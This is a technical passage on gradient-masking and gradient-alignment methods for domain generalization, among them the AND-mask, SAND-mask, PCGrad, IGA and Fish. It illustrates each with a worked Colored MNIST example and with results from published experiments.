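They prove that the procedure settles down. Let $L$ bound how fast the gradient of the pooled loss can change, and let the learning rate be at most $1/L$. Each masked step then lowers the pooled loss by at least $\eta/2$ times the squared length of the masked gradient. The loss can't fall below zero, so these reductions cannot add up to more than the starting loss $\mathcal L(\theta^0)$, and after $k$ steps at least one visited point must satisfy

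$$\|m\odot\nabla\mathcal L\|^2\le\frac{2\,\mathcal L(\theta^0)}{\eta k}.$$

Here $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The masked gradient therefore gets arbitrarily close to zero, at least for plain gradient steps on the full dataset. But it is also zero wherever the environments disagree on every weight, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a point is invariant or even good. The proof also shows that masked training still descends the pooled loss. The mask restricts the directions it can take, but if a spurious feature lowers the loss in every environment, masked training can still learn it.

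### What the mask does to noise

Suppose the gradients on a weight are pure noise, each equally likely to be positive or negative. The probability that at least $t$ of $d$ environments agree, for $t$ above $d/2$, is

$$2\left(\tfrac12\right)^{d}\sum_{k=t}^{d}\binom dk .$$

If a weight's gradient is independently as likely to be positive as negative in each of $d$ environments, all $d$ signs agree with probability $2^{1-d}$. With a million such weights, a mask that requires unanimous agreement would still let about 500,000 of them update with two environments and about 2,000 with ten.

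When there are few environments, even these counts overstate the mask's effect, because the weights that pass have larger average gradients. Two gradients of opposite sign mostly cancel when averaged, so blocking them removes little. The last column below gives the calculated effect for Gaussian noise.

| Environments | Noise weights that pass a unanimous test | Reduction in the squared length of the averaged noise |
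|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 1 in 4 | 43% |
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 78% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 98.7% |

Parascandolo's group prove the general version for $n$ weights with independent Gaussian gradients. As the number of environments $d$ grows, the squared length of the pooled gradient shrinks in proportion to $n/d$. With the mask, it shrinks at least as fast as $n/c^d$ for some $c$ above 1, if the required share of agreeing environments is fixed above one half. This is because the probability that a weight passes the mask falls exponentially in $d$. In a simulation with 3,000 weights and an 80% agreement requirement, the masked gradient was exactly zero every time the number of examples exceeded 100.

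The theory supports using the AND-mask when there are dozens of environments, or when each example is treated as its own environment, but gives very little reason to use it when there are only two.

### The running example under the mask

For the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, the table shows where training with small steps ends if both weights start at zero and the mask requires all environments to agree. The test environment again has a colour correlation of −0.8. As before, the figures are calculated from the example's settings, not taken from a published paper.

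| Colour correlations in training | Pooled training (shape, colour) | AND-mask (shape, colour) | Test accuracy, pooled | Test accuracy, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and −0.4 | (0.48, 0.15) | (0.50, 0) | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9, 0.9 and −0.1 | (0.37, 0.46) | (0.50, 0) | 10% | 75% |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | (0.29, 0.60) | (0.30, 0.51) | 10% | 10% |

The mask works as intended when colour's correlation with the label reverses between the environments. Starting from zero weights, a gradient step in either environment would raise the shape weight, but a step in A would raise the colour weight and a step in B would lower it. The mask therefore keeps the colour weight at zero. The two colour gradients still have opposite signs as the shape weight rises, so training ends at a predictor that uses only shape.

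With correlations of 0.8 and −0.4, though, the mask lowers the test loss from 0.48 to 0.38 but doesn't improve accuracy, because pooled training already gives shape more weight than colour. This is true for any two environments where colour's correlations have opposite signs, since their average can't exceed 0.5. The mask changes the predictions when there are three environments and colour has a strong positive correlation in two of them but a negative one in the third. Pooled training then relies on colour, while a mask that requires all three environments to agree excludes it.

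With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the setting closest to the real Colored MNIST, the mask fails. At first, the gradients in both environments increase both weights, so training follows the pooled path until the weights reach about (0.30, 0.51). There the shape gradient in A turns positive while B's is still negative, and the mask blocks shape. The colour weight rises slightly further until B's gradient on it also changes sign, and training stops. The mask has ended training a little early, and the predictor still relies mainly on colour. Starting from the shape-only predictor doesn't help either, because the weights drift to about (0.35, 0.49), the optimum for environment B.

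Masking's success also depends on each feature having its own weight. With the mixed inputs $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and correlations of 0.8 and −0.4, the environments soon disagree about both weights. Masked training then stops at a model that barely uses either feature, equivalent to a weight of 0.06 on both shape and colour.

### Experiments with spirals, shuffled labels and a game

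Parascandolo and colleagues built a synthetic dataset with a shortcut that differs in every environment. Two coordinates place each example on one of two interlocking spirals, and the spiral determines the label in every environment. Another 32 coordinates hold the shortcut, which is a random vector specific to the environment, with its sign reversed for one of the two classes. A simple linear rule on the shortcut coordinates classifies all 32 training environments perfectly, while the spirals take much longer to learn. In the test data the shortcuts are random, so a model that relies on them does no better than chance.

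The experiments used small fully connected networks with 1,280 examples per environment. The search covered network size, learning rate and standard regularisers such as dropout and weight penalties. The methods tested also included IRM and domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network towards features that do not reveal the environment. Only the AND-mask reached perfect test accuracy, with a threshold of 1 and a penalty on large weights. Domain-adversarial training failed because the network could make the environments look alike using the shortcuts alone. Without the mask, networks in the same configuration learned the spirals only once there were 1,024 environments.

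The dataset suits a sign test unusually well. The shortcut vectors are random, so the chance that all 32 have the same sign on a given coordinate is about one in two billion. A sign test would detect most other spurious features less reliably.

Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021) later replicated the spirals experiment in *SAND-mask*, using 16 environments and choosing the training settings in two ways. When they chose by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, the AND-mask reached 88.0% on the test set, IRM 54.7% and pooled training 45.8%. When they chose by accuracy on the test environment, the AND-mask reached 97.25% and pooled training 94.2%. So pooled training can find the spirals if its settings are chosen using test accuracy. The mask's advantage is mostly in finding them without that help, which is the situation that matters in practice.

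Parascandolo's group treated every image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, as its own environment. They trained a ResNet with batches of 80 images, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. With random labels, a network can only memorise individual images, and the network without a mask did so. Raising the mask's threshold slightly prevented this memorisation. With the correct labels, the network still learned and generalised at those thresholds, though a high enough threshold reduced both training and test accuracy.

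The next experiment used training data with 25% of the labels shuffled. The ordinary network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With a threshold of 0.2, test accuracy rose slowly and steadily, while accuracy on the mislabelled training images fell well below chance. Low accuracy on those images is desirable because it means the network was predicting what they actually showed.

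With 80 images, a threshold of 0.2 requires at least 48 matching signs. Only about 9% of pure-noise weights would pass, so the mask plausibly filters out the idiosyncrasies of single images. But it can still keep spurious features. In the running example, with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, shape matches the label in 75% of all training images and colour in 85%. At zero weights, the sign agreement across single images is 0.5 for shape and 0.7 for colour, so a threshold of 0.6 would keep colour and discard shape. Treating each image as an environment favours whichever feature is more reliable in the pooled data. The CIFAR-10 results are evidence against memorisation, but they don't show whether the mask removes shortcuts that most of the training data share.

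The third experiment used CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels that differ in layout and background but share the same physics. Parascandolo and colleagues first trained a strong player on the full range of levels. They then trained a second network to imitate its choices, using 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels, and tested it on one state from each of 2,000 levels. They ran 1,024 trials with different settings for ordinary Adam and another 1,024 for Adam with a mask. Across the ten best runs of each, the masked version had the lower test loss.

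Parascandolo and colleagues used a different mask here for speed. Each training step used data from one level. The program kept a running average of the gradient's sign on every weight and blocked the weight's update if that average was too close to zero. In the five best runs, the average had an effective memory of about three to seven steps, so the mask compared only a handful of recent levels at a time, out of 64. The comparison also uses each run's lowest test loss at any point in training, which nobody could identify without the test levels. The result is modest support for masking in a less artificial setting. They themselves think the AND-mask is unlikely to be practical for every application.

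### Dead zones and the smoothed mask

The strictness that filters out noise can also stop learning. Shahtalebi and colleagues describe the signs of $n$ environments' gradients on one weight as picking out one of $2^n$ regions, of which a unanimous mask accepts two, all positive and all negative. In the remaining share,

$$\frac{2^n-2}{2^n},$$

the weight receives no update. That is half the regions with two environments, three quarters with three and 99.8% with ten. They call these dead zones. The figure is one minus the pass rate for pure noise, so it overstates the problem for weights with a real signal. Still, adding environments improves the filter and enlarges the dead zones at the same time, by the same arithmetic.

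In the running example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are stuck anywhere in a four-sided region between the optimum for A, at (0.21, 0.71), and the optimum for B, at (0.35, 0.49). The pooled optimum is inside this region. Masked training stops when it reaches the region's edge, so the final weights depend on the initial ones.

Shahtalebi's group tested three consequences on the spirals, with 20 random seeds. Momentum keeps the optimiser moving in the direction of earlier steps, so it carries a weight across a dead zone even though the current gradient is masked. Without momentum, the AND-mask failed to solve the task. Adding noise to the spiral coordinates lowered accuracy, as one would expect when a tiny gradient can change sign and block all the others. Results also varied with the initial weights.

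Their replacement, the SAND-mask (for "smoothed AND"), takes the sizes of the gradients into account as well:

$$m_j=\max\left(0,\ \tanh\left[\frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\left(\Big|\frac1d\sum_e\operatorname{sign}(g_{e,j})\Big|-\tau\right)\right]\right),\qquad \sigma_j^2=\frac{\operatorname{var}(g_j)}{\operatorname{avg}(g_j)^2}.$$

The factor $1/\sigma_j^2$ is the square of the mean-to-deviation ratio. With $\tau=0.9$, gradients of −0.8 and −0.001 give a mask of 0.10, where the AND-mask would give 1. The colour gradients at the start of the running example, −0.8 and −0.6, give a mask above 0.99, so the mask still does not block colour.

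The SAND-mask's formula does less about dead zones than its name suggests. Whenever sign agreement is at or below the threshold, the expression in square brackets is zero or negative and the mask is zero. At any given threshold, the SAND-mask therefore blocks updates to every weight that the AND-mask blocks, and it shrinks many of the other updates. It can allow updates in a dead zone only if the threshold is lowered, which Shahtalebi and colleagues recommend and which its check on gradient sizes makes safer. With two environments, lowering the threshold doesn't help, because opposite signs give an agreement of zero. With settings chosen on the training environments, the SAND-mask reached 49.2% on the spirals, far below the AND-mask's 88.0%. Shahtalebi and colleagues say they can't yet explain the gap.

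They also point out that any mask, because it adds nothing to the loss, gives no signal that the model has reached a good solution. Training continues to push towards a lower pooled loss, which is how masked training in the running example moves the model away from the shape-only predictor. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* uses another continuous mask, an exponential function of the disagreement, to fine-tune language models.

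### Gradient surgery

Other researchers came to the same operation from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and their gradients interfere. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other:

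$$g_A' = g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\|g_B\|^2}\,g_B,$$

and likewise for $g_B$, using the original $g_A$. If the inner product is zero or positive, both stay as they are. With more than two tasks, each gradient goes through this procedure against all the others in random order, and the update adds up the results.

Yu and colleagues designed PCGrad to reach a low average loss sooner. They argue that conflicting gradients do harm when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step that helps one task a little can then hurt another a lot. They prove that, for two tasks with convex losses and a small enough step, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the combined loss or to a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed. But someone trying to avoid spurious features does not want the minimum of the combined loss.

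In the running example with correlations of 0.8 and −0.4, the average gradient for the first pooled step is (−0.50, −0.20). The AND-mask changes this to (−0.50, 0). PCGrad, averaged in the same way, gives (−0.56, −0.20), which leaves the colour component almost unchanged and strengthens the shape component. Training with small PCGrad steps ends with a colour weight of about 0.1, compared with 0.15 for pooled training and zero for the AND-mask. With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the gradients start out nearly parallel, so PCGrad does nothing at first.

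*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad doesn't minimise a clear objective at each step and that its convergence result covers only two tasks. It also observes that PCGrad works well only with the random ordering, and infers that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may not always be right.

*Domain Generalization via Gradient Surgery* (Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to environments instead of tasks and compared projection with masking. Its Agr-Sum rule keeps a gradient entry if its sign is the same in all environments and sets it to zero otherwise. This is the AND-mask with a threshold of 1, except that Agr-Sum adds the gradients instead of averaging them. A second rule, Agr-Rand, replaces each conflicting entry with a random number of about the same size as the agreeing entries, so that no weight stays frozen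 throughout training.

They fine-tuned AlexNet, an older image network, on three image collections with four sources each. For each collection, they trained on three sources and tested on the fourth. PACS and Office-Home both mix photographs with artwork, and Office-Home covers everyday objects. VLCS contains only photographs, which come from four earlier datasets. Each accuracy below is an average over the four held-out sources, with 20 runs for each.

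| Images | Pooled training | Agr-Sum | Agr-Rand | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 63.89% | 65.80% | 65.30% | 63.77% |
| VLCS | 70.66% | 70.61% | 70.45% | 70.96% |
| Office-Home | 44.71% | 46.09% | 46.01% | 44.74% |

Masking raised accuracy by one or two percentage points where the sources look very different, but not where they are all photographs. The largest gain was on cartoons, from 57.80% to 61.52%. On one of the photographic sources in VLCS, accuracy fell by a statistically significant one point. PCGrad's accuracy stayed close to that of pooled training throughout. Mansilla and colleagues suggest that conflicts between environments are subtler than conflicts between tasks, so a gentle correction like PCGrad's has little effect. The running example is consistent with this, because projection can leave the average on a disputed weight almost unchanged.

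Any rule that discards part of the gradient might help just by making training harder, as dropout does. To check this, Mansilla's group ran the same procedures on three batches from a single source, chosen at random at each step, so the signs still had to match but the batches no longer came from different environments. On PACS, comparing different sources did better for three of the four held-out sources. This is good evidence that the comparison between environments contributes something, but it doesn't identify what the mask removed, because nobody has labelled the spurious features in these images.

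### A threshold on the mean-to-deviation ratio

A sign test ignores the difference between gradients of −0.8 and −0.6, which in the running example is the only early evidence that colour is unreliable. Chowdhury and Terejanu's method, CGLearn, can use this difference because it updates a weight only if the ratio of the environment gradients' mean to their standard deviation reaches a threshold.

With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 and exact gradients, while the colour weight is zero, the ratio for colour stays at its starting value of 7 and the ratio for shape stays infinite. A threshold of 16 therefore blocks colour permanently, and training ends at the shape-only predictor, which it could not reach with the AND-mask.

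Real gradients are noisier. With 100 images from each environment, shape would pass a threshold of 16 on the first step only about 39% of the time, and colour about 13%. The result then depends on the threshold, and if colour still predicts the label in the validation environment, validation will favour a threshold that lets colour pass.

The main test of CGLearn used synthetic regression data with ten input variables, five of them causes of the target and five effects. The data came from three environments that differed in noise strength, with the most extreme one kept for validation, and each of eight variations of the problem had 50 trials. CGLearn had the lowest error in most variations, followed by IRM and then pooled training. Invariant causal prediction did well on the effects but badly on the causes, because it is so conservative that it rejects most variables of either kind.

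In the tests on random subsamples of one dataset, the error on the causes fell in all eight variations, while the error on the effects, which are the spurious variables, fell in five and rose in three. The error on the effects fell in all four variations where the noise in the target depended on the environment setting (from 8.28 to 7.22 in one case), but in only one of the four where that noise was constant. Random subsamples have the same underlying correlations, so comparing them can filter out unstable estimates but gives no direct information about which correlations would change in other environments.

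For neural networks, Chowdhury and Terejanu apply the threshold to the ratio computed from the first layer's gradient lengths, and later layers train as usual. Because lengths have no sign, two opposite gradients, $g$ and $-g$, pass at every threshold.

In that exact case the mistake is harmless, because the average of $g$ and $-g$ is zero and the weights don't move. It becomes harmful when the gradients don't fully cancel. Gradients of −0.8 and +0.6 on a single weight have a length ratio of 7, which is above a threshold of 4, so the weight is updated with their average, −0.1. The signed ratio is 0.14, below even the lowest threshold that Chowdhury and Terejanu tried. If three environments have gradients $g$, $g$ and $-g$, the length ratio is again infinite and the update uses the average, $g/3$. Keeping the signs, for example by dividing the length of the average gradient by the spread of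 the gradient vectors, would fix this.

The published results for this version are mixed. Chowdhury and Terejanu clustered four tabular datasets into artificial environments and held out each cluster in turn. CGLearn cut the test error from 6.43 to 5.49 on Boston house prices and from 3.47 to 2.29 on the resistance of yacht hulls. On two wine-quality datasets it improved accuracy by one or two percentage points. On Colored MNIST it reached 93.1% in training and 29.1% at test, compared with 17.1% at test for pooled training and 66.9% for IRM. Predicting from colour alone gives 85% on the training images, so the network must also have memorised some of the flipped labels. Chowdhury and Terejanu blame the low test accuracy on the dataset, in which colour favours the same label in both training environments. That is an obstacle, but colour is slightly less reliable in one environment than in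 the other, and IRM learns to rely mostly on shape from the same two environments.

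## Training objectives that reward aligned gradients

A mask changes each update but not the loss, so training still moves towards a low pooled loss. Alignment objectives add a term to the loss that favours weights where the environment gradients agree. The two main versions penalise the variance of the gradients between environments or reward their inner product. On the running example, only the variance penalty changes what the model relies on.

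### When an invariant predictor is the best one

Koyama and Yamaguchi derived the variance method, Inter-environment Gradient Alignment (IGA), from the more basic question of when an invariant predictor is also the best predictor. They define the best predictor as the one with the lowest worst-case loss across all the environments the model might meet.

An invariant feature meets the controllability condition if every environment has a counterpart in which the feature has the same distribution and the rest of the input adds no information about the label beyond what the feature provides. For example, suppose a photograph shows a dog on grass on a windy day. A photographer could reproduce the wind and the light in a studio and photograph the same dog in front of a green screen. The dog would look the same, but the background would no longer carry any information about the label.

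The proof compares an environment with its counterpart. In the studio, the background doesn't help predict the label, so a predictor that uses both the dog and the background has at least as high a loss there as the invariant predictor. The invariant predictor has the same loss in the studio as in the field, because the dog's appearance and its relation to the label are the same in both. So for any environment, the other predictor's loss in the counterpart is at least as high as the invariant predictor's loss in the original, and its worst-case loss can't be lower.

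In the running example, the counterpart is an environment where colour has no correlation with the label. The shape-only weights (0.5, 0) give a loss of 0.375 in every environment, and in this one any other weights give a higher loss. If every possible environment had a colour correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, the condition would fail, and following colour would be right at least 80% of the time, compared with 75% for shape.

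### From invariance to a penalty on gradients

Many features are invariant, including useless ones such as a constant. Koyama and Yamaguchi therefore look for the invariant feature that carries the most information about the label:

$$\max_{h}\; I(Y;h(X))\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(Y\mid h(X),e)=P(Y\mid h(X)).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The solution, called the maximal invariant predictor, is the best predictor in the worst case if some invariant feature meets the controllability condition and all invariant features can be computed from a single one. This result also covers nonlinear features, which the original guarantee for IRM did not.

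Gradient descent can't enforce a constraint on probability distributions directly, so they translate it into one about gradients. To represent the label's distribution in environment $e$, they use the network after one step of size $\alpha$ on that environment, with weights $\theta-\alpha g_e$. To represent the distribution that ignores the environment, they use the network after a step along the average gradient, with weights $\theta-\alpha\bar g$. The constraint then requires these networks to make the same predictions, which they do if every $g_e$ equals $\bar g$. For small steps, Koyama and Yamaguchi approximate the average difference between the predictions by a constant times the between-environment variance $V$. With $\bar L$ for the pooled loss, the training objective becomes

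$$\min_\theta\;\; \bar L\big(\theta-\alpha\,\bar g(\theta)\big)+\lambda\,V(\theta).$$

The penalty applies to differences between the gradients at $\theta$, but the loss term is computed after the shared step, at $\theta-\alpha\bar g$. The final predictions also use these stepped weights.

### The variance penalty on the running example

With colour correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the two environment gradients differ by $0.1\,(w_2,\;w_1-2)$, so

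$$V=0.0025\,\big[(w_1-2)^2+w_2^2\big].$$

As before, these figures are calculated from the example's settings. The penalty is zero only at (2, 0). A model with these weights correctly ignores colour, but its scores are four times too large. Its loss is 1.5, three times that of a model that always outputs zero.

The shape weight of 2 comes from the colour entry of the gradient, which is $w_2+c_e(0.5\,w_1-1)$. At $w_1=2$ the term containing the colour correlation $c_e$ is zero, because a model that overshoots on shape by this much makes errors uncorrelated with colour in every environment. The slope that IRM penalises is zero at (0.5, 0), where the scale is right, and at (0, 0). At (2, 0) it is 3 in both environments, so IRM would penalise this point heavily.

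IGA's shared step corrects the scale. At (2, 0) the gradient is (1.5, 0) in both environments, and a step with $\alpha=1$ moves the weights to (0.5, 0), the shape-only predictor. If we leave out the step and add the penalty to the pooled loss, a $\lambda$ of 200 gives weights of (1.23, 0.14). With the step, the same $\lambda$ gives (0.50, 0.06). Both models follow shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so both are 75% accurate in the test environment, where pooled training gets 10%. The model switches from colour to shape at a $\lambda$ of 20 without the step and about 10 with it.

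The same overshoot occurs in a regression problem that Koyama and Yamaguchi analyse, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ with a coefficient of 1, and $Y$ affects $X_2$ by an amount that varies between environments. The penalty is zero only when the weights are (2, 0), and a step of the right size brings them back to (1, 0).

The method also shows why equal gradients are stronger evidence than gradients that only point the same way. In the running example, the test loss is eight times B's loss minus seven times A's, so if the gradients in A and B are equal, the test gradient is the same too. At zero weights, the gradients in A and B have a cosine of 0.99 but differ slightly. Multiplying them by −7 and 8 magnifies the difference enough to give the test gradient for colour the opposite sign.

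Koyama and Yamaguchi give a general, approximate version of this argument. Their objective bounds the loss in any weighted mixture of the training environments, even one with negative weights, but more negative weights require a larger $\lambda$. In their experiments, accuracy on coloured digits levelled off only when $\lambda$ reached about 10,000.

### How well the variance penalty works

Koyama and Yamaguchi tested IGA on Colored MNIST and on a harder version of their own, which adds a blue channel to some of the images. A quarter of the labels are flipped in images without blue, and three quarters in images with it. How often blue appears varies between environments, but these flip rates do not, so digit shape and blue together form an invariant feature. The figures below are accuracies in the worst environment, with training environments included in the comparison.

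| | Colored MNIST | With the blue channel |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| IRM | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| IGA | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Best possible from digit shape alone | 75% | 25% |
| Best possible from invariant features | 75% | 75% |

On the harder version, IGA's accuracy is well above the 25% that a model could get from digit shape alone, so the network must have learned to use blue. This supports looking for the most informative invariant feature instead of any invariant one. IGA's lead over IRM on the original dataset is less convincing, because Arjovsky and colleagues got 66.9% from IRM on their own test set.

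A second set of tests used linear problems that other researchers had designed to test invariance methods. In half of them, a matrix mixes the input variables. With five training environments, mixing raised the AND-mask's error from 0.00 to 0.46 on one problem and from 0.01 to 0.50 on another. This is direct evidence that sign tests depend on the choice of coordinates. IGA handled the mixing, but so did pooled training. In the main results, their errors differed by at most 0.03 across all eight combinations of problem and number of environments, so these tests don't show that the penalty helped.

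*Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics* (Yuan, Park and Lejeune, 2022) tested IGA outside its original paper, comparing IGA, IRM and a third method with ordinary training. The models predicted how much energy a block of material stores when stretched, given a map of its stiffness in the shape of a handwritten digit. In one problem, the digits were up to 90 or 100 times as stiff as the background in the training blocks, and up to 50 or 75 times as stiff in the test blocks. The inputs in this problem change while their relation to the target stays roughly the same, so it tests something broader than resistance to spurious features. In most cases the invariance methods did better than ordinary training, though Yuan and colleagues still see a compelling need for more robust methods.

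Batch noise is the main practical obstacle because it inflates the measured $V$. Koyama and Yamaguchi computed every gradient on the full dataset and reported that they could not train a good invariant predictor with smaller batches. This kept them from applying IGA to larger datasets such as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

### Rewarding the inner product

Shi, Seely and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward the inner product instead, by subtracting its average over all pairs of environments from the pooled loss:

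$$\min_\theta\;\;\bar L(\theta)-\gamma\,\frac{2}{E(E-1)}\sum_{e<f}g_e\cdot g_f .$$

They call this inter-domain gradient matching. Summing over pairs is cheap, because the squared length of the summed gradient, minus the squared lengths of the separate gradients, gives twice the required sum. The expensive part is minimising the objective. The inner product already contains first derivatives of the loss, so its own gradient contains second derivatives:

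$$\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B)=H_A\,g_B+H_B\,g_A,$$

where $H_A$ and $H_B$ are the Hessians of the two environments. A program can compute these products without writing out the full matrices, but it has to keep much more of the calculation in memory. Shi and colleagues could not fit the method on a 32-gigabyte graphics card with a small ResNet and batches of 32 photographs. They tested the direct objective only on synthetic data.

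The objective also has no guaranteed lower bound. Far from any minimum, gradients are large and often point the same way, so their inner product can be very large. In the running example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, any $\gamma$ above 0.37 allows the objective to decrease without limit as both weights grow. Shi and colleagues avoided exploding gradients in their synthetic experiments with the direct objective by normalising the inner product, which turns it into a cosine.

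### How Fish avoids second derivatives

Fish is their cheaper approximation. It makes a copy of the model and trains the copy for one small step on each environment in turn, in random order. It then moves the original model part of the way towards the copy:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\epsilon\,(\tilde\theta-\theta),$$

where $\tilde\theta$ are the copy's final weights and $\epsilon$ is a fraction. The procedure uses only ordinary gradients, and nothing in it computes an inner product.

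The inner product enters because the copy has already moved when it reaches the second environment. With two environments in the order A, B and a step size of $\alpha$, a Taylor expansion (an approximation of B's gradient at the new point by its value and rate of change at the old one) gives

$$\tilde\theta\approx\theta-\alpha g_A-\alpha\,(g_B-\alpha H_B\,g_A)=\theta-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\alpha^2H_B\,g_A .$$

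The reverse order gives the same result with $H_A\,g_B$ in the last term. Averaging over the two orders leaves

$$\tilde\theta-\theta\approx-\alpha(g_A+g_B)+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_A\cdot g_B).$$

The copy's movement therefore reduces the pooled loss and, to a lesser extent, increases the inner product. Shi and colleagues prove that the movement left after removing the pooled part approaches the direction of the inner product's gradient as $\alpha$ shrinks. They adapted the argument from Reptile, a meta-learning algorithm whose successive steps use batches from the same task.

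Their theorem gives the direction of the extra term but not its size. Dividing the last formula by $2\alpha$ shows that, with two environments, Fish behaves on average like gradient matching with $\gamma=\alpha/4$. A step size of 0.1 therefore gives a $\gamma$ of only 0.025. With $E$ environments, $\gamma$ is $\alpha(E-1)/4$, as long as all the steps together remain small. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Fish gives up direct control of $\gamma$. They derived a version that restores that control, but found that changing $\gamma$ made little difference.

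If $\epsilon$ is 1, the model becomes the copy, and Fish is ordinary training with batches that come from one environment at a time. To test whether this is enough, Shi and colleagues trained models that way at three reduced learning rates. Accuracy on the photographs in VLCS was between 72.7% and 74.7%, compared with 77.6% for Fish and 77.5% for pooled training with mixed batches. So Fish depends on the partial move back towards the original weights, not just on taking the environments one at a time.

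*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) groups Fish, IGA, the AND-mask and Fishr together as gradient-matching methods. It also likens Fish to MLDG, an earlier meta-learning method that uses some of the training environments for learning and the others for testing.

### Two synthetic successes

Shi and colleagues illustrate gradient matching with a linear classifier that has four on-off features. In half of the examples, every feature is off and the label is 0. In another 40%, the invariant feature and one spurious feature are on, and the label is 1. Each of the two training environments and the test environment has a different spurious feature. In the last 10%, only the invariant feature is on, and 30% of these examples have label 1.

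In each training environment, the spurious feature predicts the label with 97% accuracy and the invariant feature with 93%. A model trained on the pooled data gives its largest weights to the two spurious features in that data. Neither feature is ever active in the test environment, so the model misclassifies the 40% of examples where the third spurious feature appears instead.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weights (invariant, then spurious) |
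|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 97% | 57% | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3, 0.0 |
| Gradient matching | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 |
| Fish | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 |

Their other synthetic experiment uses simple pictures of squares and ovals. Each training environment has two colours of its own, one for all its squares and one for all its ovals. The test pictures use the same colours, assigned to shapes at random. A network can classify the training pictures either by shape or by memorising which colour goes with which shape, and the number of colours to memorise grows with the number of environments.

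The experiments used from 5 to 50 environments, with results averaged over five runs for each setting. Every method reached 100% training accuracy. On the test images, gradient matching and Fish exceeded 90% accuracy with 10 or more environments and came close to 100% with 20 or more. Pooled training stayed near chance up to 20 environments and reached 95% only with 40 or more. Fish ran about ten times as fast as the direct gradient-matching objective. With 15 environments, the cosine between environment gradients rose during training with Fish and stayed flat during pooled training.

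These are large effects, but in both experiments each shortcut works in only one training environment. Learning that a particular shade of pink means "square" doesn't help in an environment without that shade. But in Colored MNIST, the colour shortcut works in both training environments.

### An objection to the variance penalty, tested

Shi and colleagues argue that the IGA penalty has no effect if pooled training finds weights that are optimal in every training environment. All the environment gradients are zero at those weights, so their variance is zero too. The same holds for the IRM penalty. Shi and colleagues say that gradient matching avoids this problem because it favours other solutions where the gradients align.

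The four-feature example shows that their criticism of IGA is correct. With a squared-error loss, pooled training would end with weights of 0.3 on the invariant feature and 0.7 on each of the two spurious features. These weights predict the average label exactly for every kind of input in both training environments. Both gradients are therefore zero, so IGA would leave the weights unchanged for every value of $\lambda$, and test accuracy would stay at 57%.

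But the gradient of the inner product, $H_A g_B+H_B g_A$, is also zero when $g_A$ and $g_B$ are zero, so the pooled solution is a stationary point of gradient matching too. In the squared-error version, the pooled solution remains a minimum for any $\gamma$ up to about 0.38, and above that value the objective has no minimum.

The difficulty remains when a cosine replaces the inner product. Suppose the weights move slightly away from the pooled solution but still predict the right label whenever a spurious feature is on. All the remaining errors then come from inputs that are the same in both environments, so the two gradients are identical and their cosine is 1. Such weights exist arbitrarily close to the pooled solution. The cosine objective therefore doesn't single out the invariant feature by itself, and the success Shi and colleagues report probably also depends on where training started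 and how long it ran.

The running example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 tests the opposite situation, in which the pooled optimum is not optimal for either environment.

| Training objective | Final weights (shape, colour) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled loss | (0.29, 0.60) | 10% |
| IGA, $\alpha=1$, $\lambda=200$ | (0.50, 0.06) | 75% |
| Inner product, $\gamma=0.3$ | (0.30, 0.60) | 10% |
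| Cosine with a large weight | about (0.35, 0.49) | 10% |
| Fish, $\alpha=0.1$ | (0.29, 0.60) | 10% |

Here the variance penalty works and gradient matching has almost no effect. Moving from the pooled optimum to the shape-only predictor raises the inner product by 0.28 and the pooled loss by 0.16, so the move lowers the objective only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.56. At those values, the objective no longer has a minimum. Rewarding cosine similarity with a large weight instead leads to a point next to environment B's optimum, where B's gradient is tiny and can easily line up with A's, but the predictor still gives colour more weight than shape.

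The calculation uses exact gradients, which helps IGA more than it helps Fish. IGA's variance penalty works here because two gradient entries differ by 0.2, a difference that would be hard to detect with small batches.

### Choosing a better direction with Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching

Later methods try to improve on Fish without computing second derivatives. Do and colleagues object to Fish's sequential steps because each one pulls the copy of the model towards whichever environment is next. Their method, Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching (POGM), trains a separate copy on each environment, starting from the same weights. It then compares each copy's total movement, which is less noisy than single-batch gradients.

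Let $h_e$ be the sum of the gradients along the path of the copy for environment $e$, and let $\bar h$ be the average of these sums. POGM looks for a direction $d$ that agrees as well as possible with the environment it agrees with least:

$$\max_{d}\;\min_e\; h_e\cdot d\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|d-\bar h\|\le\kappa\,\|\bar h\|.$$

Maximising the minimum prevents good agreement with some environments from hiding a conflict with another. The constraint keeps the update close to that of pooled training, which Do and colleagues chose as the centre because it is simple and performs well. In practice, the search is over one weight per environment instead of a full direction. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* applies the same construction to the gradients of different tasks.

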